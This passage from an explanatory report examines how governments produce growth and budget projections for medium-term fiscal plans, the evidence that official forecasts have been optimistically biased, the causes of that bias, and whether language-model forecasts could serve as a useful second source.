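# Can language models improve the forecasts behind medium-term government plans?

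## What a medium-term plan forecasts and why growth errors matter

A medium-term plan is a government's published path for spending, revenue, borrowing and debt, usually three to five years ahead. Finance ministers use it to decide how much departments may spend, whether taxes have to rise, and whether the government will meet its fiscal rules, the limits it has set itself on borrowing or debt. The plan depends on forecasts, above all the forecast of economic growth. The growth or budget forecast that a government adopts for its plan is called the official projection, and official projections have often been too optimistic. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can now produce growth forecasts on request, giving ministries a cheap second source. How useful that source is depends on how the plan uses the official projection and how errors in the projection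 affect debt.

### What a plan contains and who makes the forecasts

The European Parliament and Council's regulation *on the effective coordination of economic policies and on multilateral budgetary surveillance* (2024) requires European Union member states to submit medium-term plans covering four or five years, depending on the length of their parliamentary terms. Each plan must contain a path for net expenditure, the economic assumptions behind it, and the government's reforms and investments. Net expenditure is roughly the spending a government controls directly. It excludes interest payments and the part of unemployment benefits that rises and falls with the business cycle, and it is adjusted for new tax measures. The Council, where national ministers meet, sets the path, and the European Commission then checks spending against it. This check takes little account of growth, so a government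 can keep to its path and still finish with more debt than it planned if growth falls short.

*Forecasting Performance and Sensitivity Analysis*, a statement in the Australian Government's 2025–26 Budget, describes how the Treasury, the country's finance ministry, makes its forecasts. The Treasury forecasts the economy with econometric models and professional judgement. For most taxes, it starts from the last recorded receipts, applies growth rates from the economic forecast, and adds the estimated effect of new policy. It forecasts payments programme by programme, consulting the agencies concerned.

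The United Kingdom's official forecasts come from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent fiscal institution (a public body outside the finance ministry that makes or checks official projections). The OBR has existed since 2010 and publishes five-year forecasts, normally twice a year. The Institute for Government's *How does the Office for Budget Responsibility produce economic and fiscal forecasts?* describes how it shares the work with government departments. The OBR forecasts the economy with a model it owns jointly with the Treasury, but chooses the data and assumptions itself. It then commissions the tax authority to forecast each tax and the welfare department to forecast each benefit, and it can challenge their assumptions. For departmental budgets, it starts from the government's announced totals. It used to accept that departments would keep to these totals, apart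 from small underspends, but since 2024 it has had the power to forecast an overspend.

In the autumn 2026 round, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) completed its first economy forecast on 8 September and sent it to the departments, which returned their tax and spending forecasts the same day (*Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2026). The fiscal forecast before new measures was ready on 18 September. Adding the Budget's measures took until 22 October.

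An independent body may also have to rely on the government's growth forecast. Australian law requires the Parliamentary Budget Office to use the government's latest economic assumptions, so the fiscal figures for the first four years of its *2026-27 Medium-Term Budget Outlook* (2026) are identical to the budget's. The office models the following seven years itself, but on the same economic assumptions, so it cannot correct a growth forecast that is too high. EU governments may ask their independent fiscal institutions for an opinion on the economic forecast, but these opinions become compulsory only in 2032, and then only where the institution has the capacity. Anyone judging a plan therefore needs to find out who chose the growth figure, even when an independent body published the plan.

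### From growth to debt

Growth forecasts for five years ahead depend less on booms and slumps than forecasts for next year, and more on potential output, the level to which the economy returns once temporary shocks have faded. *Medium-Term Forecasts*, a chapter in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2014 review of the Fund's forecasting, treats estimating potential output as a critical but unreliable step. Nobody observes potential output directly, and estimates change even for years long past. The Fund's estimates of US potential growth in 1998 ranged from 2.3% in one edition of its *World Economic Outlook* to 4.3% in another.

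Growth then determines the tax base: the wages, profits and household spending on which taxes fall. In the UK, income tax and National Insurance contributions bring in about 18% of GDP this year, out of total receipts of 41%, and both follow earnings. Value added tax follows consumption. To estimate quickly how a change in the base affects revenue, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) uses a spreadsheet of elasticities, which measure how each tax responds to a small change in the economy. *The OBR ready reckoner* warns that the spreadsheet scales the effect of a small change, usually one percentage point, in a straight line, and adds together effects that are more likely to multiply. It is therefore least reliable for large shocks such as the pandemic, and it cannot allow for changes in taxpayers' behaviour.

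Taxes fall on money incomes, so revenue depends more on nominal GDP (output at current prices) than on real growth. Australia's 2023–24 Budget forecast real growth of 1½%, and the outcome was 1.4%. It forecast nominal growth of 1¼%, but the outcome was 4.1%, mostly because commodity prices were higher than expected, and tax receipts beat the forecast by A$17.1 billion. According to the Australian Government, errors in nominal GDP forecasts tend to produce larger errors in tax receipt forecasts, because a progressive income tax takes a larger share of income as incomes rise. Freezing tax thresholds has a similar effect. With UK thresholds frozen until 2031, the Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that an extra percentage point on earnings and prices raises income tax and National Insurance receipts by £7 billion a year on average, about £2.5 billion more than if thresholds rose with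 prices.

Borrowing is the difference between spending and revenue, which are both much larger, so a small percentage error in either can produce a large percentage error in borrowing. The OBR expects UK receipts of about £1,513 billion in 2029–30. The government's main fiscal rule requires a budget surplus that year, excluding investment, and in the central forecast the government meets the rule by £15 billion. A 1% shortfall in receipts would use up the whole margin.

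A growth error affects the debt ratio twice, because it changes both the borrowing that adds to debt each year and the GDP that debt is measured against. In a November 2025 exercise, the OBR found that productivity growth half a percentage point a year below its forecast could raise borrowing by about £40 billion by 2030–31. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that a change of one percentage point in the growth and inflation forecasts, which is not unusual, can make the difference between a sustainable debt path and an explosive one.

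### A worked example

Suppose a government has revenue of 40, spending of 43 and debt of 60 in an economy with a GDP of 100. Prices stay constant and revenue remains at 40% of GDP. The government plans to increase spending by 1.5% a year, whatever happens to the economy. It officially projects GDP growth of 2.5% a year, but the outturn, the value eventually recorded, is 1.5%.

| | Today | Year five as forecast (growth 2.5%) | Year five as it turned out (growth 1.5%) |
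|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 113.1 | 107.7 |
| Revenue | 40 | 45.3 | 43.1 |
| Spending | 43 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Deficit | 3 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Deficit, % of GDP | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Debt, % of GDP | 60 | 61 | 70 |

In the forecast, spending grows more slowly than the economy and falls from 43% to 40.9% of GDP. Revenue keeps pace with GDP, so the deficit falls from 3% to about 0.9%. In the outturn, spending and GDP grow at the same rate, so the deficit stays at 3% even though the government spends exactly what it planned. All of the forecast improvement depended on GDP growing at 2.5% while spending grew at 1.5%. If GDP growth had fallen short by half a point instead of a full point, the deficit would have ended at about 2%.

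The debt ratio ends nine percentage points higher than planned. Extra borrowing adds about six points, and the other three come from dividing the same debt by a smaller GDP.

Real cases can be worse than this example, which leaves out interest on the extra borrowing and holds spending fixed. In a slump, benefit payments rise and governments often add emergency support. The Australian Government notes that in economic shocks it has tended to overestimate receipts and underestimate payments at the same time. Inflation can reduce the damage by raising money incomes, although it also raises the cost of benefits and of debt linked to prices.

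### Forecasts that hold only under stated policy

An official projection is normally a conditional forecast, which holds only under a stated condition such as current policy staying in force. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) gives two conditions for the office's central forecasts: the government does what it has said it will do, and no shocks occur. It also describes later policy changes as "the rule rather than the exception".

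Australia's budget is based on an assumption of no policy change, under which there are no further income tax cuts for a decade and temporary programmes end on schedule. The Parliamentary Budget Office has to adopt this assumption but says it has not held in the past. Its central projection shows the budget back in surplus from 2034–35. It also modelled alternatives in which governments behave more as they have before, raising tax thresholds with prices each year and, in some versions, keeping road grants and the public service closer to their usual size. In these alternatives, a surplus within the decade becomes unlikely even though growth is the same as in the central projection.

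Policy changes made after a forecast complicate judging its accuracy. In March 2024 the OBR forecast borrowing of £87 billion for 2024–25, and the outturn was £152 billion. Receipts matched the forecast almost exactly, but spending was higher, partly because a new government raised departmental budgets that autumn. It would be odd to hold that part against the forecaster. The Australian Treasury removes the effect of later policy decisions from past errors when it estimates the uncertainty around its fiscal forecasts. Anyone comparing two forecasters has to make the same adjustment or check that both treated future policy the same way.

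### Bias and the typical size of a miss

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outturn, so a positive error on growth or on the budget balance means the forecast was too optimistic. The mean error is the average of the errors and measures bias. If it stays positive over many forecasts, the forecaster has an optimism bias. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, and it measures the typical size of a miss in either direction.

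Four invented growth forecasts from each of two forecasters, A and B, show why one number is not enough.

| Year | Outturn | A's forecast | A's error | B's forecast | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | +2.0 | 1.5% | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.0% | −2.0 | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 | 2.5% | +0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 | 2.5% | +0.5 |

A's errors sum to zero, so A is unbiased, but every one of its forecasts missed by at least one point. Its squared errors are 4, 4, 1 and 1, which average 2.5, so its root mean squared error is about 1.6 points. B's mean error and root mean squared error are both 0.5 points, so B is clearly the better guide for any single year.

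The choice is less obvious for a medium-term plan. If these were four successive years of one plan, A's errors would cancel and the forecast of GDP in year four would be almost exactly right. B's errors would add up and leave forecast GDP 2% too high, so with a revenue share of 40%, revenue would fall short of the plan by about 0.8% of GDP. The two measures are linked, since the squared root mean squared error equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors. B's error is all bias, which someone who knew B's record could subtract, but that correction would not help with A's errors because they contain no bias.

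Finance ministries also use the root mean squared error to draw ranges around a forecast. In the 2025–26 Budget, the Australian Government expected nominal growth of about 3¾% a year over three years, with a 70% range from 1½% to 6%. The range for receipts in 2025–26 was about three times as wide as the range for payments, as one would expect if growth errors affect the budget mainly through revenue. Such ranges assume that future errors will resemble past ones, and they mislead if the forecast at their centre is biased. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office showed this for Italy, where the Fund's growth forecasts had regularly been too high. A fall in output over five years looked very unlikely around the biased forecast, but the risk was no longer negligible once the evaluators removed the bias.

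### Language models as forecasters

A user can ask a language model for a forecast in writing. The user typically supplies recent data, defines the variable and the year, and asks for one number or a range, such as one that should contain the actual figure with 80% probability. A forecasting agent is a language model set up to search for information and reason in several steps before it forecasts. An ensemble combines several forecasts, often by taking their average or median. These forecasts may come from different models or from repeated runs of one model, since the same request can produce a different number each time. Mean error and root mean squared error apply to single-number forecasts as they do to a ministry's, but ranges and probabilities need different scores. A model asked only for the deficit in 2030 may return a figure that allows for tax cuts nobody has announced, so a fair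 comparison with the official projection requires the user to state the policy condition that projection uses.

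## How far official growth and budget projections have missed

Whether a language model could improve on official projections depends on the usual size and direction of their errors, and on how many years ahead they look. Economists have measured these errors for several dozen governments, for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and in particular detail for the United Kingdom. Forecasts for two or more years ahead have mostly been too optimistic, while those for the next year have sometimes been too pessimistic. Some of the largest budget misses had little to do with growth.

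### How economists measure bias

To measure bias, a researcher collects old editions of a forecast and calculates the error in each edition's figure for every later year. The researcher then groups the errors by horizon, because forecasting next year is a different task from forecasting five years ahead, and tests whether the mean error at each horizon differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

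Statistical offices revise GDP for years, so the outturn used to judge a forecast can change. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested the IMF's twice-yearly forecasts for 2004–17 against the figure in the following autumn's edition. A later figure would have mixed the forecasters' errors with changes in the data.

They also left out years of war and natural disaster, and the whole of 2009, when the financial crisis cut growth almost everywhere. Economies occasionally collapse but hardly ever boom by a similar amount. Suppose an economy grows by 2% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 4% in the tenth, so that its average growth is 1.4%. A forecaster who always says 2% is exactly right nine times and still has a mean error of +0.6 points, without any wishful thinking. Dropping the bad year brings the mean error to zero, which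 is fair to the forecaster. But the finance ministry still has to borrow through the bad year, so errors that include the crises are a better guide to the risk in its plan.

Short records also make tests for bias weak. Suppose a country's growth forecasts five years ahead are half a point too high on average, with a root mean squared error of 1.8 points, close to what Celasun and colleagues found for the typical advanced economy. The errors then have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so an average over 13 years is uncertain by about half a point, as much as the bias itself. Detecting that bias with the usual confidence would take nearly fifty years of records, or more if one year's error tends to resemble the next year's. Researchers therefore pool countries, but this helps less than the number of countries suggests. A world recession produces errors in the same direction everywhere,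 so thirty countries' errors for 2009 are closer to one independent observation than to thirty.

### Governments' own forecasts

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) pools official forecasts from 33 countries. Of these, 26 are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States. Most are European because the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, which caps deficits at 3% of GDP, requires members to publish their budget forecasts. For other countries, Frankel had to search national sources one by one and often found nothing.

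Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, repeated the budget calculation with data up to 2011. They kept only the 24 countries with at least ten years of forecasts, so that countries with mostly crisis-year records would not drive the result. The table shows their figures beside Frankel's.

| Horizon | Growth, 33 countries (points) | Budget balance, 33 countries (% of GDP) | Budget balance, 24 countries (% of GDP) | Budget balance, 17 European countries (% of GDP) |
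|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Two years | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Three years | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Even an ideal forecaster would make larger errors at longer horizons, because less is known about more distant years, but those errors would average about zero. The errors in official projections do not, and the average error three years ahead is several times the average error one year ahead. The later years of a medium-term plan, which a government can least easily check, are therefore also the most biased.

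Growth errors account for a good part of the budget errors. In Frankel's data, each point by which growth fell short of the forecast left the budget balance about half a point of GDP below its forecast. A growth bias of 1.8 points would therefore explain roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 points of budget bias at three years. The remaining 0.6 points would exist even if the growth forecasts had been right on average. Frankel suggests that some of it arises because governments publish budget plans that they hope to meet and then spend more than the plans allow.

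For the United States and the United Kingdom, the average error in three-year budget forecasts was about 3% of GDP. That was roughly the size of their average deficits, so the two governments repeatedly forecast the end of a deficit that then continued. Frankel and Schreger found a similar pattern in the European countries they studied. For each point of GDP in a country's deficit, its government forecast an improvement of about 0.6 points over the next three years. The actual improvement was about 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A government with a deficit of 5% of GDP would therefore forecast a reduction of nearly three points and achieve little more than half a point.

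Forecasts were more optimistic in booms. For each percentage point by which output stood above its trend when a government made a forecast, the three-year error rose by about 0.3% of GDP for the budget balance and about 0.7 points for growth. Governments seem to have treated good years as normal. Frankel also tested the size of the gap from trend, whether above or below, and concluded that official forecasters overestimate both how long booms last and how quickly slumps end. The boom result should be discounted somewhat because a trend fitted afterwards already reflects the slump that followed, so an economy in 2007 looks further above its trend today than it did to forecasters at the time.

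Many of the European countries in Frankel's sample of three-year-ahead forecasts have data only for 2001–2009, so the worst recession in decades makes up a large share of their records and raises the average errors. The recession does not explain all of the bias, however. Frankel and Schreger plotted European budget errors year by year and found that forecasts were generally too optimistic throughout 1995–2011, though most of all after 2008.

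Budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average, and Chile underestimated its growth by 0.8 percentage points one year ahead. Earlier work that Frankel reviews suggests that Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to lower the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Because the direction of the error varies by country, an average across countries is a poor guide to any one finance ministry's forecasts, and anyone judging a plan needs that ministry's own record.

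More recent European evidence shows the opposite bias. *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (Cronin and McQuinn, 2020) examined the growth forecasts that 23 EU governments submitted each spring from 2013 to 2018, after the EU had tightened its rules and given national fiscal councils a role in forecasting. The forecasts were too pessimistic, by 0.26 percentage points for the current year and 0.34 for the next. The European Commission's forecasts for the same countries were slightly worse, at 0.36 and 0.44 points too low. Both the mean and median errors differed significantly from zero, so a few extreme cases do not explain the result. The study excluded Ireland and Malta because of their very high recorded growth, and including them would probably have made the forecasts look even more pessimistic.

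During these years of recovery, output in most of the countries was below capacity, and forecasters relied heavily on the recent past. An extra percentage point of growth in the previous year raised a government's forecast for the current year by about half a point. Forecasts made this way will be too low while growth is picking up and too high when it turns down. Cronin and McQuinn also consider another explanation, that outside scrutiny had made governments cautious, but they cannot separate the two because they have only six years of data, nearly all from one phase of the cycle.

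Their result does not overturn Frankel's, because they looked only one year ahead and the bias Frankel found was largest at two and three years. But it shows that one-year forecasts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the period. Official projections would therefore look too pessimistic in a test of a language model over a recovery, and too optimistic in a test that included 2008–09.

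### The IMF's forecasts

The IMF's growth forecasts are a useful comparison for official projections because they cover nearly every country on the same timetable and the Fund does not face elections. They are not official projections themselves, since no government has to adopt them. Celasun and colleagues found that in the median country, the forecasts were about 0.1 percentage points too low for the current year and about right for the next year. They were about 0.3 points too high two years ahead and about 0.5 points too high three to five years ahead. In a quarter of countries, the forecasts for three to five years ahead were more than one point too high.

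Over a five-year plan, the median bias in growth forecasts would leave forecast GDP about 1.8% too high in the final year. A government that collects 40% of GDP in revenue would then overestimate that year's revenue by about 0.7% of GDP.

Celasun and colleagues also compared the IMF's growth forecasts with forecasts that simply repeat each country's average past growth. The IMF was far more accurate for the current year, but three to five years ahead, the average did better in close to half of all countries. In about half of advanced economies, the average matched or beat the IMF as early as the spring forecast for the following year. Any language model offered as a medium-term forecaster should have to beat that average too, since it takes only a minute to calculate.

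The record has improved in some places. Compared with 1990–2003, the IMF's bias fell by between 0.4 and 1 point in the typical emerging or low-income economy. In most advanced economies, forecasts for three or more years ahead became slightly more optimistic, probably because forecasters did not foresee how weak growth would stay after the financial crisis and during the euro area's debt crisis. These figures exclude 2009. With that year included, forecasts for advanced economies hardly improved, even at short horizons.

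An earlier study seems more favourable to the IMF. *An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth* (de Resende, 2014), a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office, examined forecasts three to five years ahead between 1990 and 2012. The forecasts met basic standards of efficiency for 70–80% of member countries, meaning roughly that the information available at the time would not have predicted their errors. The study found no sign of bias built into the Fund's forecasting process. But it also found optimistic forecasts for several countries in every region, at every level of development, and both with and without an IMF lending programme.

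The two studies disagree less than their wording suggests. Celasun and colleagues found statistically significant optimism three to five years ahead in more than a quarter of countries, and significant pessimism in about 6%. The remaining two-thirds or so had no detectable bias, which is close to de Resende's share. But with so few years of data, a country's forecasts can be half a point too high and still pass such a test. The share of countries that pass is therefore weak evidence of how biased their forecasts are. The direction of the significant bias is more informative, since it is about four times as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

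*Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts* (Sholomytskyi, 2026) extended the evidence to 2023 for 29 economies and again found the forecasts too optimistic. Growth in other economies tends to rise and fall with growth in the United States and China, but the IMF's forecasts showed less of this common movement than the historical data, and the gap did not narrow between 1999 and 2023. The forecasts also reflected only weakly the historical link between growth and inflation. Sholomytskyi recommends using structural models, which estimate such links from data, to check the judgement of the economists who forecast each country.

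It is uncertain how much accuracy would improve if forecasts accounted for links between countries. Celasun and colleagues found that when the IMF misjudged current-year US growth, about 13% of that error also appeared in the forecast for the median country, and the connection was statistically significant in only a small minority of countries. Missing these links matters most to a finance ministry that takes its foreign demand forecast from one source and its domestic growth forecast from another. A language model that writes each country's forecast separately could also miss them.

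### The United Kingdom's record

International averages do little to explain why a particular forecast failed, but the Office for Budget Responsibility publishes enough detail to do so for 2024–25. Borrowing that year was £152 billion, or 5.2% of GDP, while the OBR had forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024. Outside forecasters missed by similar amounts.

The OBR divides each miss on spending and each miss on receipts into the effects of an economy that differed from its forecast, policies that ministers announced later, reclassified items in the national accounts, and everything else, such as faulty models and judgements. Subtracting the receipts effects from the spending effects gives the effects on borrowing.

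| Reason borrowing differed from forecast (£ billion) | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Different economy | −28 | −2 |
| Later policy changes | +53 | +25 |
| Reclassification | +2 | +2 |
| Other forecasting differences | +39 | +40 |
| Total extra borrowing | +66 | +65 |

In March 2023 (first row), the OBR overestimated real growth over the following two years by 0.8 points in total. Weaker growth usually raises borrowing, but the economic surprises together reduced it, because the OBR underestimated inflation by much more. The cash value of GDP grew by 11.2% over the two years instead of the forecast 6.6%. Higher wages, prices and profits brought in about £68 billion more tax than forecast, while higher inflation and interest rates added about £40 billion to spending on debt interest and benefits. A better forecast of real growth alone would not have improved the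 OBR's forecast of this year's borrowing.

Policy changes had the opposite effect. After March 2023, ministers cut the main rate of employee National Insurance twice, at an estimated cost of £19 billion in 2024–25, and raised departmental spending by about £33 billion. The OBR could not have included these decisions, because it normally assumes that current policy continues. But some of them were responses to the same inflation that had raised receipts. The government had fixed departmental budgets in cash in 2021, and ministers later topped them up because rising prices had reduced what they could buy. Some of the £53 billion is therefore a delayed cost of inflation, and economic surprises are hard to separate from policy changes.

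The last row most resembles ordinary forecasting error, at about 1.4% of GDP at both horizons. Corporation tax came in £9 billion below the March 2024 forecast for reasons other than the economy and policy, mostly because of small companies. Income tax from self-employed people and business partners also fell short. The OBR expected departments to underspend their investment budgets by more than they did, as it had the year before, and its forecasts for accounting adjustments and local authority spending were about £13 billion too low. Nearly all of these errors made borrowing look lower than it turned out to be. An optimism bias would produce this pattern, but one year's errors are not enough to establish such a bias, and the table's split of the error is itself an estimate. For some taxes, the OBR had no detailed calculation and assumed that receipts grow 1.1 times as fast as the cash value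 of the economy.

The OBR's five-year comparison shows that a small error in borrowing can hide much larger errors in spending and receipts. The pandemic made the March 2020 forecast out of date within weeks, so the OBR evaluated its July 2020 central scenario instead. That scenario put borrowing in 2024–25 at £116 billion, £36 billion below the outturn. Spending, however, was £216 billion higher than in the scenario, and receipts were £180 billion higher. The OBR had assumed that prices would rise by 7.7% over the period, but they rose by 23.8%. Inflation raised both spending and receipts, so the two errors mostly cancelled out in the borrowing figure. Testing the scenario on borrowing alone would have made it look much more accurate than it was.

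The OBR's March 2023 forecast was too optimistic about borrowing but too pessimistic about debt. It put public sector debt at 102.4% of GDP for 2024–25, and the outturn was 93.2%. Most of the difference arose because GDP was larger than forecast. Inflation raised it in cash terms, and statisticians later revised up their estimates for earlier years. Early repayment of Bank of England loans to commercial banks also lowered the debt. Forecasters could not have been expected to predict the GDP revisions, so anyone comparing debt forecasts has to remove their effect before drawing conclusions about skill.

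The UK's forecast errors had several causes and were not all on the optimistic side. Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, and the OBR had to forecast how long the effects would last. In early 2022 it expected knock-on effects on other prices to add 25% to the direct effect of higher energy prices, but it later put the figure nearer 50%. Forecasts based on current policy could not include ministers' later changes to tax and spending plans. Better models or data might have reduced the errors in some individual tax and spending lines. The OBR's forecast for real growth was too high in March 2023, too low in March 2024 (1.2% against an outturn of 1.5%) and too high again in October 2024 (2% for 2025 against an outturn of 1.4%).

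In its 2023 working paper, *The OBR's forecast performance*, the OBR compared the 27 forecasts it had made in 13 years with the actual results and found that it had tended to overestimate real growth and underestimate borrowing. According to a later update, which the financial news service MNI quoted, the OBR underestimated annual real growth by 0.4 points one year ahead and overestimated it at longer horizons. Celasun and colleagues found the same pattern of caution followed by optimism in the IMF's forecasts for many countries.

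The working paper also concluded that the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's had been before 2010, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament. Frankel's figure for the UK, an average error of 3% of GDP, is based on Treasury forecasts, so it is not a reliable estimate of how wrong a UK projection is likely to be today.

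### Whether over-optimism causes harm

Excessive deficits often follow optimistic forecasts, but that alone does not show that the forecasts caused them. When a budget turns out worse than forecast, the forecast was optimistic by definition, so the two will always go together. Showing causation requires knowing whether the finance ministry would have spent less or taxed more if the projection had been lower. Frankel is right to conclude only that the bias "probably contributes" to excessive deficits.

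In the best-known example, the White House projected in 2001 that the United States would run surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. The ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of about the same size. Frankel considers the forecast a major reason Congress approved large tax cuts and spending increases, though an administration determined to cut taxes might have found another argument. Chile's forecasts, by contrast, were not too optimistic, and it ran surpluses in the boom of 2002–07. But Chile had also reformed its budget institutions, which could explain both the forecasts and the surpluses.

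It is also hard to show that optimistic forecasts cause recessions. Booms make forecasters optimistic and often end in slumps, so optimism would come before recessions even if it did no damage. Showing cause requires differences in optimism unrelated to a country's prospects. The study that comes closest is Beaudry and Willems (2022). *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Aktuğ and Rezghi, 2025) summarises it as showing that over-optimistic IMF growth forecasts can induce short-run contractions. Beaudry and Willems used the way the IMF assigns mission chiefs, the officials who lead its work on each country. Some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others, and which country gets which chief is largely a matter of chance. Countries that happened to get an optimist were more likely to suffer a contraction a few years later, apparently because government and private borrowers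 had taken on too much debt.

That is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but an optimistic mission chief may also give laxer policy advice, which could have caused part of the harm. The study also concerns the IMF's forecasts, and a government that commissions its own optimistic projection may already have decided to spend the money. A more accurate projection would then change the published deficit, but not necessarily the budget.

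## Why official projections err, and which causes a better forecaster could remove

Whether a more accurate forecaster would improve a medium-term plan depends on why the official projection was wrong. A better forecast can help a ministry that lacks information or misreads it. If the ministry could already get a good forecast but prefers a more convenient one, a more accurate forecaster will not help unless someone makes the ministry use its forecasts. Several causes usually operate at once, so economists look for comparisons in which only one of them could explain the difference in errors.

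### Incentives and the 3% limit

The Stability and Growth Pact gave euro-area governments a reason to forecast deficits below 3% of GDP, because a forecast above the limit could bring a warning from the European Commission. To test whether this affected official forecasts, Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, compared them with the average forecast from Consensus Economics' monthly survey of private economists, pairing forecasts made no more than two months apart. Between 1999 and 2007, governments rarely forecast a deficit above 3%, so the distribution of their forecasts breaks off at the limit. Neither the private forecasts nor the actual deficits show such a break.

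The difficulty of forecasting cannot easily explain this. Both groups were forecasting the same budgets at about the same time, and an unexpected recession would have misled them both. A deficit of 3.1% is no harder to foresee than one of 2.9%. Only the legal consequences change at 3%, and they fall on governments. The comparison also does not depend on actual results, so the 2008 crisis cannot have produced the gap between the two sets of forecasts.

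Sincere intentions alone do not explain this optimism well. A budget forecast is partly a statement of intent, and a government may sincerely mean to bring its deficit under the limit while private economists doubt that it will. But some sincere plans would have succeeded, and actual deficits would then have gathered below 3% as well. Greece's plans adjusted little to experience. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP the next year and a surplus within three years. The deficit was 4–5%, and the government went on forecasting steady improvement every year for a decade. In a draft of the same paper, Frankel and Schreger (2014) wrote that the optimism looked designed to "game" the checks on deficits, not to talk up the economy in general. In the later version, they also allow for wishful thinking.

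German federal plans changed in a similar way under the Maastricht Treaty's deficit rules. Heinemann's *Planning or Propaganda?* examines the plans from 1968 to 2003. After the rules took effect in late 1993, the plans showed the deficit falling by about 0.3% of GDP more than before, allowing for recent growth, the starting deficit and the party in power. Most of the extra optimism came from spending that ministers expected to fall. Forecasts were not significantly more optimistic in election years, although other European studies that Frankel and Schreger review do find an election effect. The German result is weaker evidence of motive than the break at 3%, because it rests on ten years of plans under the new rules, and growth was also slow in those years after unification.

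Motive explains much more of the bias in budget forecasts than in growth forecasts. In Frankel and Schreger's sample, official budget forecasts two years ahead were too optimistic by 1.1% of GDP on average and private ones by 0.6%, so private forecasters avoided nearly half of the error. Official growth forecasts were 1.2 percentage points too high and private ones 1.1 points too high, so replacing the official forecast with the private average would have left about nine-tenths of the bias. These shares are rough because the average errors are uncertain, and they may understate the role of motive if private economists start from the official figures.

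Frankel and Schreger also measured how much of a government's extra optimism, relative to private forecasters, later turned into error. Suppose a government forecasts a deficit one point of GDP smaller than private forecasters do. If its error also turns out one point larger, the extra optimism carried no information, and the best forecast uses only the private figure. If the error is half a point larger, the best forecast is the average of the two. For budgets two years ahead, each point of extra optimism added about one point of error. For growth one year ahead, it added between 0.7 and 1.2 points. For growth two years ahead, it added about 0.5 when they compared countries within the same year and zero when they did not. Private forecasts therefore help identify governments that are habitually too optimistic, but they are of little help in predicting when a slump is coming. The Greek government,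 for example, forecast higher growth than private forecasters did in 11 years out of 12.

They therefore propose requiring governments to plan on forecasts from the private sector or from an independent body that politicians cannot pressure. Private forecasters had usually been right about which countries would breach the limit, so governments had better forecasts available and did not use them. Without the requirement, an even more accurate forecaster would have made no difference.

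### Projecting fast growth forward

Private and official forecasters share most of their growth bias, partly because both expect fast growth to last. Ho and Mauro (2015), in *Prognosis*, studied growth in income per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2010. Growth in one decade was a weak guide to growth in the next, with correlations between zero and 0.5. On average, the best prediction gave a weight of about 30% to a country's own past growth and 70% to the world average. Ho and Mauro credit the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers with pointing out in 2014 that professional forecasters may neglect this reversion to the mean.

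For a developing country whose income per person had grown by 2.4% a year over the past decade, the typical joint forecast by the IMF and World Bank for the next decade was 3.1% a year. A forecast that allowed for reversion to the mean was 2.0%. This gap of 1.1 points widened for countries that had recently grown fast. The bias also grew with the forecast horizon, as Ho and Mauro (2014) had found in *Growth* by comparing IMF forecasts with actual growth.

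A forecaster can correct for this by shrinking the forecast, which means moving it part of the way towards a historical average. For example, a country's income per person might have grown by 6% a year for a decade, and its ministry might project 5%. Ho and Mauro's figures imply a world average of about 1.8%, so with their weights the corrected forecast is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1.8, or about 3.1%.

Those weights describe decades of growth across all kinds of countries, so a ministry should estimate its own from its past forecasts. Suppose an advanced economy has grown by 2% a year in the long run, and in the past its growth differed from that average by half as much as the ministry had forecast. The ministry would then lower a new projection of 3% to 2.5%. After five years, projected GDP would be 2.4% lower than under the original projection, and a government that collects 40% of GDP in revenue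 would have to plan for revenue to be lower by about 1% of GDP.

This is the easiest of the causes to remove, and removing it hardly requires a forecaster. Switching to a different forecaster may not help. Ho and Mauro found a bias of similar size in forecasts for the large emerging economies from the OECD, which used a single model for all countries, and from Consensus Economics, which averages many private views. A language model that learned from such forecasts could repeat the bias.

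Ho and Mauro suggest that forecasters keep predicting fast growth because the alternatives are hard to defend. An economist will struggle to justify predicting a sharp slowdown in a country whose schools and institutions have not changed, and one who covers a country recovering from a civil war will not want to predict another. They recommend asking why a country should continue to grow faster than average, instead of why it should slow down. A finance ministry can ask its own staff this question at no cost.

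### Optimism about planned tightening

Medium-term plans often promise to cut the deficit, and growth forecasts tend to be more optimistic when the planned cut is large. Ismail, Perrelli and Yang (2020), in *Optimism Bias in Growth Forecasts*, studied IMF forecasts for 170 countries between 2003 and 2017. They measured the planned cut as the forecast change in the primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments, and called it large when it exceeded the country's own average by half a standard deviation.

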